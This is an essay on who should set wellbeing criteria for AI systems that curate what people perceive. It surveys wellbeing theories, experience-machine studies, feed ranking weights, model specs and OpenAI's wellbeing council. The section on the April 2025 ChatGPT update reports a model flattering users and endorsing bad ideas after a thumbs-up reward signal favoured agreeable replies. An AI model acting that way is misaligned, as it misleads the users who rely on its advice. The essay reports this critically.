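# Who sets the criteria for human wellbeing when AI curates sensory experience

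## What AI curation of experience is, and what the criteria have to settle

Curation of experience means selecting, altering or generating what a person perceives or feels. Parents, doctors and film directors have long done some of it. AI systems do it continuously for very large numbers of people, and what they curate is expanding from the order of posts on a screen towards everything a person sees and hears. A system that curates for a person's benefit needs criteria of wellbeing: an account of what is good for that person, a way to measure it and a level to aim at. The candidates for setting these criteria include the company that builds the system, a clinician, the person, the system itself, the public and the law.

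Suppose a woman's partner died two months ago, and her glasses and earphones run an AI system that can filter out reminders of him. It can blur his coat on its hook, skip his photographs, and mute their wedding song when a café plays it. It can also add calming things, such as warmer light, or the sound of rain when her pulse rises. She has slept badly since the funeral and might well choose to use it tonight. Her sister thinks she needs to cry. Her doctor would allow it for a few weeks. The manufacturer has in effect already decided, through the default setting. All of them may want what is good for her, but they would give the system different instructions.

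### How far curation reaches

Ranked feeds are widespread, but they control less of a person's sensory experience than other forms of AI curation. Social media, video and music services use machine-learning models to choose which item a person sees or hears next, but they don't change the person's surroundings.

AI systems already generate media and conversation, so they can make the item as well as choose it. *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence* (Liang, 2026) describes current large models as already combining text, images and audio, and sets out a ten-year research programme to connect AI to touch, smell and taste. Research prototypes include wearables that release scents and methods for transmitting taste or regulating temperature. As a vision paper, it is better evidence of research aims and prototypes than of products on sale. The programme also covers sensing, including predicting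 emotions from face and voice and reading bodily signals from phones and wearables. A system that plays the sound of rain to a grieving woman could therefore also estimate whether the sound is having its intended effect.

Augmented-reality overlays, which add things to or remove things from a person's view of their surroundings, exist in an early form. *The Virtual Society* (Rodley, 2025), a thesis on life in immersive virtual reality, counts Apple's Vision Pro and Meta's Quest 3 among the recent virtual and augmented reality headsets. *The Experience Machine Thought Experiment Expanded*, an excerpt in Church Life Journal from a book by the philosopher Joseph Vukov, calls the present technology "glitchy, beta, cheesy". Current headsets are some way from the woman's glasses in the example, which would have to recognise one man's belongings anywhere, all day, and hide them before she noticed.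 Noise-cancelling earphones already filter sound, though crudely.

Brain stimulation skips the senses and acts on feeling or movement directly; it exists as a medical treatment, with clinicians at the controls.

Full simulation, a generated world that takes up all the senses, does not yet exist. The version that Rodley's thesis examines would run on more advanced hardware but otherwise work like today's virtual reality. Users would know that they were in a simulation, could meet other real people there, and could leave whenever they wished. Thousands to tens of thousands of people are in VRChat, a network of shared virtual spaces, at any given time. Some philosophers, including Lassiter and Kagan, regard talk of perfect simulation as futurism that distracts from the partial kind people already use. Rodley replies that we should know whether we want such a thing before we are able to build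 it. Full simulation also matters because a mistake in the criteria would be much harder to notice for a person inside one that she could not leave, or did not know to be a simulation. Someone who dislikes her feed can look up from it and compare it with her surroundings, but inside such a simulation she would have nothing to compare it with.

### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers mostly sort accounts of wellbeing into three families, and each would run the woman's glasses differently.

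Hedonism is the view that pleasure and pain alone determine how well a life goes for the person living it. On this view, the coat in the hall is bad for her only to the extent that it hurts her. Whether a hedonist would leave the filter on depends on how grief progresses. If avoiding reminders only postpones the pain, or stretches it over years, a hedonist would switch the filter off. But a hedonist cannot object to concealment itself, so if the filter works and she never finds out about it, nothing has gone wrong for her.

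On the desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. In the standard version, her desires must actually be fulfilled, whether or not she notices. The woman wants to sleep, but she also wants not to forget him, and perhaps to be someone who faces things. A secret filter could frustrate the last two desires while she felt fine. Because desires conflict and can be based on bad information, many defenders of the theory appeal to idealised preferences, meaning what she would want if she were better informed and thinking clearly. Someone then has to work out what those preferences are, and it may not be her.

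Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure, are good for a person whatever she feels or wants. If understanding one's own situation accurately belongs on the list, the filter makes her worse off in that respect, even when it is painless and she asked for it. But according to Rodley, the philosopher David Chalmers takes an objective-list approach in *Reality+* (2022) and argues from it that someone could live a good life inside a perfect simulation. Whether the theory counts against a technology depends largely on what goes on the list and who writes it.

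### The experience machine

The best-known attempt to decide between these theories is a thought experiment about curation. In *The Experience Machine*, a passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a device that could give you any experience you desired, and asked whether you would plug in. You would float in a tank with electrodes on your head, but it would feel exactly as if you were writing a great novel or making a friend. In his stricter 1989 version, you enter for life and forget having done so.

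Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, and he gave three reasons why they should. We want to do certain things, not merely have the experience of doing them; to be a certain kind of person; and to have contact with something deeper than a world that people have made. If only the felt quality of experience mattered, none of these reasons could count against the machine. The argument therefore applies to hedonism and to every other theory on which nothing can be good or bad for you unless it affects your consciousness. Standard desire theories usually avoid this objection, since most people want to live in touch with reality. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that a desire theorist has to accept that life in the machine would be better for the minority who do want to plug in.

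The same entry distinguishes two ways to read the argument. It fails as a proof, because most people valuing something does not make it valuable. The stronger reading is an inference to the best explanation, on which so many people care about reality because it is part of what is good for them. A better explanation of the same answers would weaken this argument, and from about 2010 several researchers looked for one.

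In a 2010 paper, Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario. He asked American undergraduates to suppose that their life so far had been a simulation and to say whether they wanted to unplug. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, reports that the study had three versions with 24 students in each. When real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. Half stayed when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 46% stayed when De Brigard said nothing about it. He attributed the results to status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for things as they are. People refuse both to enter the machine and to leave it, so perhaps neither choice has much to do with reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only the prison result, in which 13% chose reality, and this makes the reversal look far more complete than it was. De Brigard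 (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still holds his view, but adds risk aversion to the explanation and cites the virtual world Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experience.

Reversing the scenario also reverses the bias, however, since the machine is now the status quo. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias instead. He surveyed four first-year classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy, with one of seven scenarios on each survey. Of the 79 students given Nozick's own scenario, 66 (84%) chose reality, though about a third of these gave reasons that broke its rules, such as a worry that the machine might malfunction. Another group read about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half of his life in a machine and had nearly all of his best experiences there. Asked what would be best for him,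 about 55% chose the machine.

In later slides, Weijers breaks down that swing of nearly 40 points. Cleaning up irrelevant details accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and balancing the status quo for another 12. The effect of balancing the status quo is smaller than the debate about status quo bias would suggest. Weijers concluded only that the cleaned-up scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories such as hedonism.

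In a 2018 study, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the experience machine with pills. In their short version of the original scenario, 29% of participants said they would plug in, while 53% would take a pill that gave the same pleasure and 89% would take one that improved their general functioning. The comparison is loose, because a pill of this kind leaves perception alone. The person keeps contact with the world but gives up having feelings that fit the situation. The grieving woman's glasses hide part of her surroundings and also calm her at moments when sadness might be the fitting response.

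These results refute the claim that the experience machine alone disproves hedonism, but they do not show that people are indifferent to reality. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) pointed out that Weijers's Boris gets a much more enjoyable life in the machine, so someone could value reality and still judge the extra pleasure worth more. He reran the case with 81 online participants and made the two lives equally happy. Seventy-three said that Boris should choose the real one. Critics object that Rowland did not let participants answer "equally good", and that even a person who is almost sure of hedonism would choose reality if it meant giving up no happiness. The first objection is weaker than it seems, because participants had to explain their choice and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. The second is harder to answer. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience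 Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, similarly interprets the results as a whole as calculations about trade-offs. That seems about right to me as a description of the data, except that "reality" may be the wrong name for one side of the trade-off, because a good part of what people want from reality seems to be the other people in it. In Weijers's 2018 survey, 42% of 140 American participants thought they should accept a place in a machine. In a second group of 101, who were told that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, the figure was 68%.

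All of this comes from questionnaires about an imaginary device, and several of the samples were small groups of students, but two findings still bear on real systems. First, people's verdicts depend on where they start. The woman who finds the filter already running may keep it, but she might never have turned it on if it had arrived switched off, and neither choice would show which was better for her. Whoever picks the default therefore has some influence over what she will later endorse. Second, some people choose differently for a stranger than for themselves. Weijers's students leaned further towards pleasure when choosing for a stranger, and *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2019) likewise reports people who refuse the machine but would advise a stranger to enter it for good. Weijers thinks distance makes people more rational, but they could equally be applying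 a less demanding standard to lives they do not have to live. Nobody has separated the two explanations, which matters here because curators nearly always choose for strangers.

### Five decisions inside the criteria

Nozick deliberately left the question of control out of his experience machine thought experiment. In the 1974 version, businesses research the catalogue of experiences and the customer picks from it. In the 1989 version, the machines come from "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy". Real AI systems have no such supplier, and their criteria have to settle five questions that people can agree or disagree on separately.

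The three theories define wellbeing, but how to measure it is a further decision. The woman's pulse, her hours of sleep and her own rating of her day are proxies for wellbeing, which no instrument measures directly. Even two hedonists could disagree over whether to track tonight's sleep or next year's mood. Someone also has to decide what level is enough, because without a stopping point the system will go on adding rain. The aim could be to get her through the night, to bring her back to how she felt before the death, or to make her as content as the equipment allows.

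The fourth decision is what the system may do to reach that level. It could mute a song, which is a minor intervention. Holding back a message from the dead man's mother, who wants to talk about him, or generating his voice might calm the woman just as well, but these are more serious. The last decision is who can overrule the system. It could be the woman at three in the morning, the same woman at breakfast, her doctor, or the company. If she knows that the filter is on and can easily turn it off, a poor choice of measure does limited damage. Her protection then depends on exit, which means she can actually leave an environment or switch to another without too much difficulty.

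Three terms name what most often goes wrong when one party makes these decisions for another. Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice, without her consent, for her own good. A filter the woman asked for is not paternalistic, but it becomes so if the company refuses to switch it off because her pulse is still high. Whether that could ever be justified is a separate question. Value pluralism is the view that there are several real goods which cannot all be ranked on one scale. It differs from disagreement between people, since the woman could be deciding alone and still find no common measure for relief and faithfulness to his memory. Legitimacy is the right to decide for others, as distinct from the power or skill to do so. A company that controlled the software and predicted her moods perfectly would have both power and skill, but it would still need some further ground for deciding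 how much she ought to grieve, such as her agreement or a law she had some part in making.

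## How a view of wellbeing becomes a number the system pursues

Once someone has chosen a theory of wellbeing and a measure for it, the measure still has to become an objective, the quantity that engineers build or train the system to increase. The objective determines what the user sees and hears. The people who make these later choices may never have thought about the theory.

### From theory to screen

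*Positive AI*, a design research paper by van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024), divides the work into modelling wellbeing, assessing it, designing changes that promote it, and optimising for it. Modelling means choosing which parts of wellbeing matter in a particular setting and working out how far the system affects them. It is hard to separate the system's effects from those of other events. If the grieving woman feels worse in March, the cause may be the glasses or her partner's birthday.

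Assessment turns experience into numbers. Designers lack good methods for connecting small interview studies with the metrics used to run a large service. In an interview, the woman might say that the blank space on the coat hook frightens her, while her glasses record only a pulse of 70. Whoever picks pulse as the measure leaves out her fear unless it raises her heart rate.

The design step can involve more than the algorithm. Besides changing its recommendations, a streaming service can switch off autoplay or judge the films it buys by something other than viewing figures.

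Optimisation then forces trade-offs. It is also difficult because, as van der Maden and colleagues point out, wellbeing changes slowly while AI systems adjust quickly. The glasses could compare two recordings of rain in one evening, but it might take a year to learn whether hiding the coat helped her grieve. Engineers therefore tend to optimise for whatever responds fast. Momentary feelings respond much faster than friendship or understanding, so the result can look hedonistic even if the designer began with an objective list.

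### The ranking formula

Most feeds turn an objective into a choice by ranking. The system gathers candidate items, predicts how the person will respond to each, and gives every item a score. According to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), the score is typically a weighted combination of predicted responses and other signals, such as the credibility of a source or the variety in a playlist. In its simplest form:

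score = (weight 1 × predicted response 1) + (weight 2 × predicted response 2) + …

Suppose a system is choosing between a calm scene and an exciting clip, and it predicts continued viewing and later approval for each. The calm scene scores 0.4 for continued viewing and 0.8 for later approval, while the exciting clip scores 0.9 and 0.3. Which one ranks first depends on how much weight the system gives each prediction.

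| Weight on viewing | Weight on approval | Calm scene | Exciting clip | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Clip |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.48 | Scene |

The predictions are the same in every row. The system selects the scene whenever the weight on viewing is below one half, so whoever sets that weight also sets the criteria for wellbeing.

The definition of approval matters as much as its weight. Suppose the system asks people straight after the clip, while they are still excited, and predicted approval of the clip rises from 0.3 to 0.7. If approval of the scene stays at 0.8, the ranking reverses under the last row's weights, and the clip wins by 0.76 to 0.68.

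Real formulas have many more terms. In August 2026, X (formerly Twitter) published more of the code behind its For You feed. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that the release includes the parameters for weighing signals. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent walk-through of the code, describes about sixty predictions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post minus 234. The walk-through used AI to help read the code, but *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, by the Russian technology journalist Antipov (2026), also puts copying a link at 40 times a like.

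Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that this particular viewer will take an action, so some users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so their predicted probabilities are low. A one-in-ten chance of a like adds 0.05 to a post's score, while a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a report subtracts about 0.023. Further rules then adjust the total. For example, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score.

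The weights also change. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, reports that in the code Twitter published in 2023, a reply was worth 27 retweets and a like was worth half a retweet. A reply was therefore worth 54 likes, compared with 10 in 2026, although the prediction models behind the two figures may differ. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* reports that platforms adjust such weights frequently and that Twitter revised its 2023 file soon after releasing it. A platform could therefore apply several sets of criteria to a user's feed in a year without the user knowing.

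Engagement, meaning what people click, watch and reply to, is a proxy for what they care about. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that tested this proxy with 715 X users, who answered a survey about 19 basic values. The researchers compared posts from accounts each user followed with posts the algorithm selected. Posts that clashed with the user's values were more likely to reach the For You feed than posts that matched them. The researchers' explanation is that people often engage with things out of anger, and the platform treats that engagement as a wish for more.

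The study shows a gap between two measures, but not that users would be better off with a feed that matched their survey answers. Its first author, Ziv Epstein, accepts that such a feed could merely echo their tastes. Platforms could also use other signals. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) summarises an eight-hour workshop with 18 experts, including some from seven major platforms. The experts saw much unused potential in signals other than engagement, but also a shortage of good data. Survey answers, for example, are scarce compared with viewing data, since a person might answer a survey only twice a year.

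### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook tried to move its objective closer to wellbeing. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" over passive reading and watching. He cited research suggesting that contact with people we care about can be good for us, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. The change treated relationships as part of a good life, but Facebook measured them by how much people interacted over a post.

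In 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported the weights from internal documents. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, or a reshare without text, earned five. A "significant" comment or reshare earned 30, and multipliers depended on how the people were connected. A long comment telling the widow that she was grieving wrongly could earn as many points as a long comment offering condolences.

Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. One party's estimate is weak evidence of the size of the effect elsewhere, but it does show that people outside the company adapted to the weights. Before 2018, a lively comment thread may have been a fair sign that a post had brought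 people together, but it became a worse sign once parties were writing posts to produce such threads.

Facebook later reversed part of this. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that the company began counting every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes in 2017, then cut the weight to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it set the angry face to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes each. Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content and were no less active on the site. If that finding is right, the extra weight on anger had not increased engagement. In August 2021 Facebook also said it would rely less on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

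### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

An AI assistant writes replies instead of ranking posts, but its developer still has to choose an objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare possible replies, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. The developer can combine several such reward signals, and their relative strength affects the assistant's replies as the weights in a feed affect its ranking.

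On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. A few days later it explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for flattery. OpenAI did not publish the strength of each signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from the ratings.

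A thumbs-up records a judgement, so it seems a better proxy than viewing time, but the user gives it before she has acted on the advice. In *Position*, a paper from a leading machine-learning conference, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that approval of the next reply is a poor guide whenever people ask for help with relationships or hard decisions. They cite experiments in which flattering models made people more dependent on the system and less inclined to act considerately towards others.

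Longer trials can pick up effects that ratings miss. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a trial that assigned people to more or less flattering chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more flattering version were less satisfied with their face-to-face contacts afterwards and more likely to go back to the chatbot. If a developer counted return visits as success, the more flattering version would score higher despite this harm.

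Removing warmth doesn't solve the problem either. Anderson and colleagues point out that users complained again when ChatGPT later seemed cold. They think one default manner cannot suit everyone, because some users want a task done, some want to think aloud and some want to be challenged.

### Measuring wellbeing directly

Researchers have ways to ask people about their wellbeing, and each fits some theories better than others. In life-satisfaction surveys, people judge their life as a whole. The Satisfaction with Life Scale, published in 1985, has five statements that they rate from 1 to 7. People apply their own standards, which suits a desire theory fairly well, but they can only judge what they know about. The woman's answers would not reflect the loss if the glasses hid messages sent by her partner's mother.

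Economists can turn life satisfaction ratings into a quantity by multiplying them by time. A WELLBY, a unit used in British government guidance, is one point of life satisfaction on a scale of 0 to 10, for one person for one year. The unit makes very different policies comparable, but Ruan and colleagues object that a single figure can hide a decline in one part of life. Similarly, they argue that a person's loneliness score may stay the same while she spends fewer hours with the people she loves and has fewer of them to call when she is ill.

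Momentary-mood surveys prompt people during the day and ask how they feel now. They rely less on memory than a yearly survey does, and they come closest to measuring what a hedonist wants to know. But a bad moment can be part of a good stretch of life. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a woman in labour, who may be in severe pain and extremely happy. If the widow spent an afternoon crying over photographs, it would score badly on a mood survey, even if she later thought it had helped her more than any other afternoon that spring.

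A standard questionnaire may also miss what matters in a particular place. The dissertation *Designing Positive AI* (van der Maden, 2024) reports on a wellbeing survey that students and staff at Delft University of Technology helped to design during the pandemic. The project ran for two years and had 20,311 participants. In one study within it, with 1,719 participants, the local questionnaire did better than a globally validated one and one made for the domain. However, scores from a locally made questionnaire are hard to compare with scores from anywhere else. Three student projects, on dating, nutrition and music streaming, tested the method further, but it has not had an industrial trial.

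Benchmarks test the AI model without involving users. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Ruan and colleagues describe, scores a model's replies on seven dimensions, including relationships, character, health and faith. It combines the scores with a geometric mean, so a low score on one dimension reduces the total more than it would in an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3. The first 28 models tested scored lowest on faith, character and meaning. A developer can run such a test on every new version at little cost, but it only measures what a model writes about a good life, so a model that scores well could still keep its users from getting enough sleep.

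### Long-run outcomes as an objective

Two proposals from 2026 would go further and make wellbeing part of what a system pursues. Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. Days or weeks after a conversation, willing users would report whether they regretted a decision, understood their situation better or had made progress towards a goal.

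The technical obstacle is credit assignment. If a user has fifty conversations about leaving her job and regrets leaving three months later, it is hard to tell which reply the training process should discourage. Training works best with frequent feedback, but here it gets one late, noisy signal. The paper offers three remedies, described here from least to most expensive. The first scores each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping the user consider another person's point of view. The second trains another model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation and uses the predictions as feedback along the way. The third compares whole conversations by how they turned out, which requires following up with people over time.

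The less demanding remedies reintroduce proxies. A psychologist's marker of good advice and a model's prediction of regret both stand in for the outcome, and both need checking against real lives. None of the three remedies settles what counts as a good outcome. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to specify the long-term objective first.

Ruan and colleagues try to specify it. They give a person, organisation or society a flourishing score made up of physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. Each dimension has a weight, and the six weights add up to one. A second set of weights can give some people's flourishing more importance than others', for instance to reduce inequality. Their "return on flourishing" is the change in the score divided by the resources spent:

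return on flourishing = change in flourishing ÷ resources invested

One proposed objective for an AI system adds a weighted measure of flourishing to a weighted measure of profit, engagement or output. It has the same structure as the ranking formula and gives the same power to whoever sets the weights.

Dividing by cost can also favor a cheaper option that does less good. Suppose the filter raises the widow's score by 1 point and costs 10, while a bereavement group raises it by 4 and costs 80. The filter has twice the return, although the group does her four times as much good. The expanded formula also subtracts an earlier score from a later one. Grief often eases with time, so a simple before-and-after comparison would count recovery that would have happened anyway as an effect of the filter.

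The paper includes safeguards against some of this. An organisation should expand a system only if it does better than what would have happened without it, no dimension falls below an agreed minimum, no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss, the result holds under different choices of weights, and no feasible alternative does better. In the paper's invented example, a company changes 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but the project does not pass because workers lose autonomy and find less meaning in their work. The minimums protect people more than the ratio does, because a large gain elsewhere cannot make up for falling below one. No field trial has tested the scheme, and Ruan and colleagues say it is not ready to serve as a reward function, the score an AI system is trained to maximise.

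### When the measure becomes the target

All these measures can become less reliable once people or systems aim at them, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose a system's predictions of later approval are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The errors may cancel out when averaged over thousands of clips, but the system shows only the clips with the highest predictions, and these include a disproportionate number of overestimates. The harder the system searches for high predictions, the larger the share of overestimates among the clips it shows.

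Optimising a measure can also raise it without improving what it stands for. Glasses optimised for a high mood score could ask the question just after the rain began to play. Developers seeking a better benchmark result could train a model to mention purpose and community more often. An employer could reduce sickness absence, one of the indicators Ruan and colleagues list, by making sick leave harder to take. They warn that this figure is ambiguous even without manipulation, since absence can rise because people are getting worse or because they have better access to care.

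A system could manipulate regret, though this seems harder because regret comes later and reflects the person's own judgement. People regret only what they find out about, so a system that controls what they perceive could lower their regret by hiding the alternatives. The widow, for example, cannot regret ignoring a message that her glasses never showed her. Her preferences might also shift towards whatever the system supplies. Follow-up surveys are therefore better evidence about a chatbot, whose users still see the rest of their lives for themselves, than about a system that supplies the whole environment.

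Critics object that long-run wellbeing is too noisy and too private to measure. Anderson and colleagues accept both difficulties, but reply that engagement and retention already shape people's lives in the long run, and nobody audits the effects. Refusing to measure wellbeing leaves those targets in place, and they are not safer. The Facebook case supports their argument, since the company rewarded anger for years before setting its weight to zero, and most users had no way of knowing.

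The reply is more convincing as a case for auditing than for optimisation. If a company surveyed willing users a month later and published the results, but never trained its system to raise the scores, the survey would remain a fairly reliable check for longer. Anderson and colleagues themselves would use follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only after validation. Publishing code is only part of an audit. X let outside researchers review its code before release, according to Business Standard, but it withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that people could not exploit them. Even a complete set of weights would not show how users' lives went after they read the feed.

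A wellbeing score also carries more authority than a viewing figure. Most people know that video companies want them to keep watching, so they can discount the suggestions they get. They may trust a "wellbeing mode" much more, although its measures could be just as crude. Anderson and colleagues would therefore require its provider to disclose what the mode optimises for and how the company tests it, and would let users overrule the system or leave the mode.

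## When the company that builds the system sets the criteria

At present, the company that builds an AI system decides whether to offer anything like a wellbeing mode and how that would work. It sets the criteria through the rules it writes for the system, the training that turns those rules into behaviour, the default settings, and its decisions about which features to release. Of these, outsiders can usually read only the rules.

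### From written rules to behaviour

The best-known set of rules is OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the models behind ChatGPT should behave. Every instruction has one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override the root rules at the top. Below them come OpenAI's system rules, then instructions from developers (companies that build products on OpenAI's models), and then requests from users. Guidelines come last, and a user can override one without mentioning it. For example, asking for a realistic pirate implicitly allows swearing. OpenAI says it puts as many instructions as possible at this lowest level to avoid being paternalistic.

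Suppose the widow's glasses ran on such a model. If she told it to stop being so gentle, her request would override a guideline about warmth. But if the glasses' manufacturer had told the model to keep her calm, it would normally follow the manufacturer, because developers outrank users. OpenAI expects developers who restrict people too much to lose customers to competitors, so her protection would depend largely on whether she could buy different glasses.

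In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that any employee can propose a change to its rules for model behaviour, dozens have written parts of the text, and a group from across the company approves the final version. The rules usually describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what the models do. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the rules, partly because training cannot cover every situation and can accidentally teach the wrong lesson.

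Training also adds criteria through the people who rate replies. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write and rank replies. They told the contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness while collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the training signal for many replies depended on who rated them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed a method that relies less on human raters. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having a model criticise its own replies against written principles, which produces new training data. Someone still has to choose those principles, and they matter more when human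 raters have less influence.

A training signal can also override a written rule. OpenAI had published rules against its models flattering users before the April 2025 update made ChatGPT do so.

Product defaults are easier to see. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT, which becomes the default when a user gives an age under 18 or the company's software predicts one. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) lists its tighter limits on material about self-harm, eating disorders and violence, and its ban on suggesting that the chatbot has feelings for the user. Elgan argues that OpenAI has admitted it knows how to make the product less harmful and chooses not to for adults. This goes too far as a general claim, since a limit that suits a 14-year-old may be paternalistic for a 40-year-old. The argument is more persuasive for the ban on claiming feelings,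 because adults can also be misled about whether a chatbot has feelings for them.

It is unclear whether these defaults work. Child-safety specialists complained that OpenAI had not published error rates for its age prediction, according to 24tv.ua's *ChatGPT для подростков уже запущен, но у экспертов есть серьезные сомнения*. In October a watchdog group found that some of the promised protections failed, according to ABC News's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

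### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models about wellbeing

OpenAI does not want its models to pursue anyone's wellbeing as a goal of their own. A model may pursue only the goals that follow from its instructions, and OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal rather than the model's. When a request is ambiguous, the model should assume the user has a "weak preference" for self-actualisation, kindness, truth and the flourishing of humanity. This is a thin account of the good, and a user's instructions can override it. When a request seems to go against the user's interests, the model may push back as a conscientious employee would, but should then respect the user's decision.

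In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to care about the people it talks to and to give weight to their long-term flourishing as well as what they want now. Apart from a short list of absolute prohibitions, the constitution mostly explains Anthropic's reasons and leaves the balance to Claude's judgement.

The companies also treat dependence differently. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. If she relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other support in her life. This is a test of idealised preferences, and the model has to judge what the person would endorse. OpenAI instead uses a rule, added in the October 2025 edition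 of its Model Spec, that requires models to respect people's real-world ties and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. The rule is root-level and so binds everyone, which means that an adult who wants a chatbot as her only companion cannot turn it off.

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models not to moralise at adults. OpenAI says, for example, that a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should help without first demanding an ethical justification. Anthropic tells Claude to lean towards respecting people's autonomy when they want help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves. OpenAI added separate principles for teenagers in December 2025, which GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles* calls more specific than what came before.

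OpenAI's approach is easier to check. OpenAI argues that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would make the value judgements and people would have no text to dispute. Anthropic's approach may suit the widow better, because it is hard to write a rule in advance that separates the nights when she needs to cry from those when she needs to sleep. But if Claude misjudged which she needed, she would find it harder to show that it had broken a rule. Each company makes the final decision on its own text, although OpenAI has surveyed the public about its rules and said in *Collective alignment* (2025) that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

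### OpenAI's wellbeing council and the adult-content plan

In autumn 2025 OpenAI sought outside advice on wellbeing. It had promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that a council of experts would help it "define and measure well-being", two of the decisions that any set of criteria requires. It introduced the council on 14 October in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025).

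The council began with eight members, and OpenAI's page later listed six. David Bickham studies young people's use of social media at Boston Children's Hospital, and Mathilde Cerioli works on AI and children's development at the nonprofit everyone.AI. Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech uses computational methods to study mental health online. Tracy Dennis-Tiwary and David Mohr are professors who work on digital tools for mental health, and Robert Ross is a former paediatrician who led a large health foundation. Sara Johansen, a psychiatrist, was one of the original eight. By August 2026, when she spoke for OpenAI in *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), she was its head of mental health and well-being product policy. Her move gave the company expertise, but it also shows how close the advisers and the company were.

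OpenAI asked the council to advise, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, but did not give it a vote. The company wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

Hours after the launch, chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing The Wall Street Journal. Altman defended the plan by saying OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". The company first aimed to release the feature in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026.

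OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026. All eight members objected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They warned that adults could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to get access. One member, citing users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

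At one stage of testing, the age-prediction system classified about 12% of minors as adults, NDTV reported in *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases*. By an internal estimate, roughly 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. If the error rate had held for all of them, about 12 million minors would have been classified as adults. OpenAI employees had also listed other risks, including compulsive use and a drift towards more extreme material. A spokesperson said the company was training its models to discourage exclusive emotional bonds.

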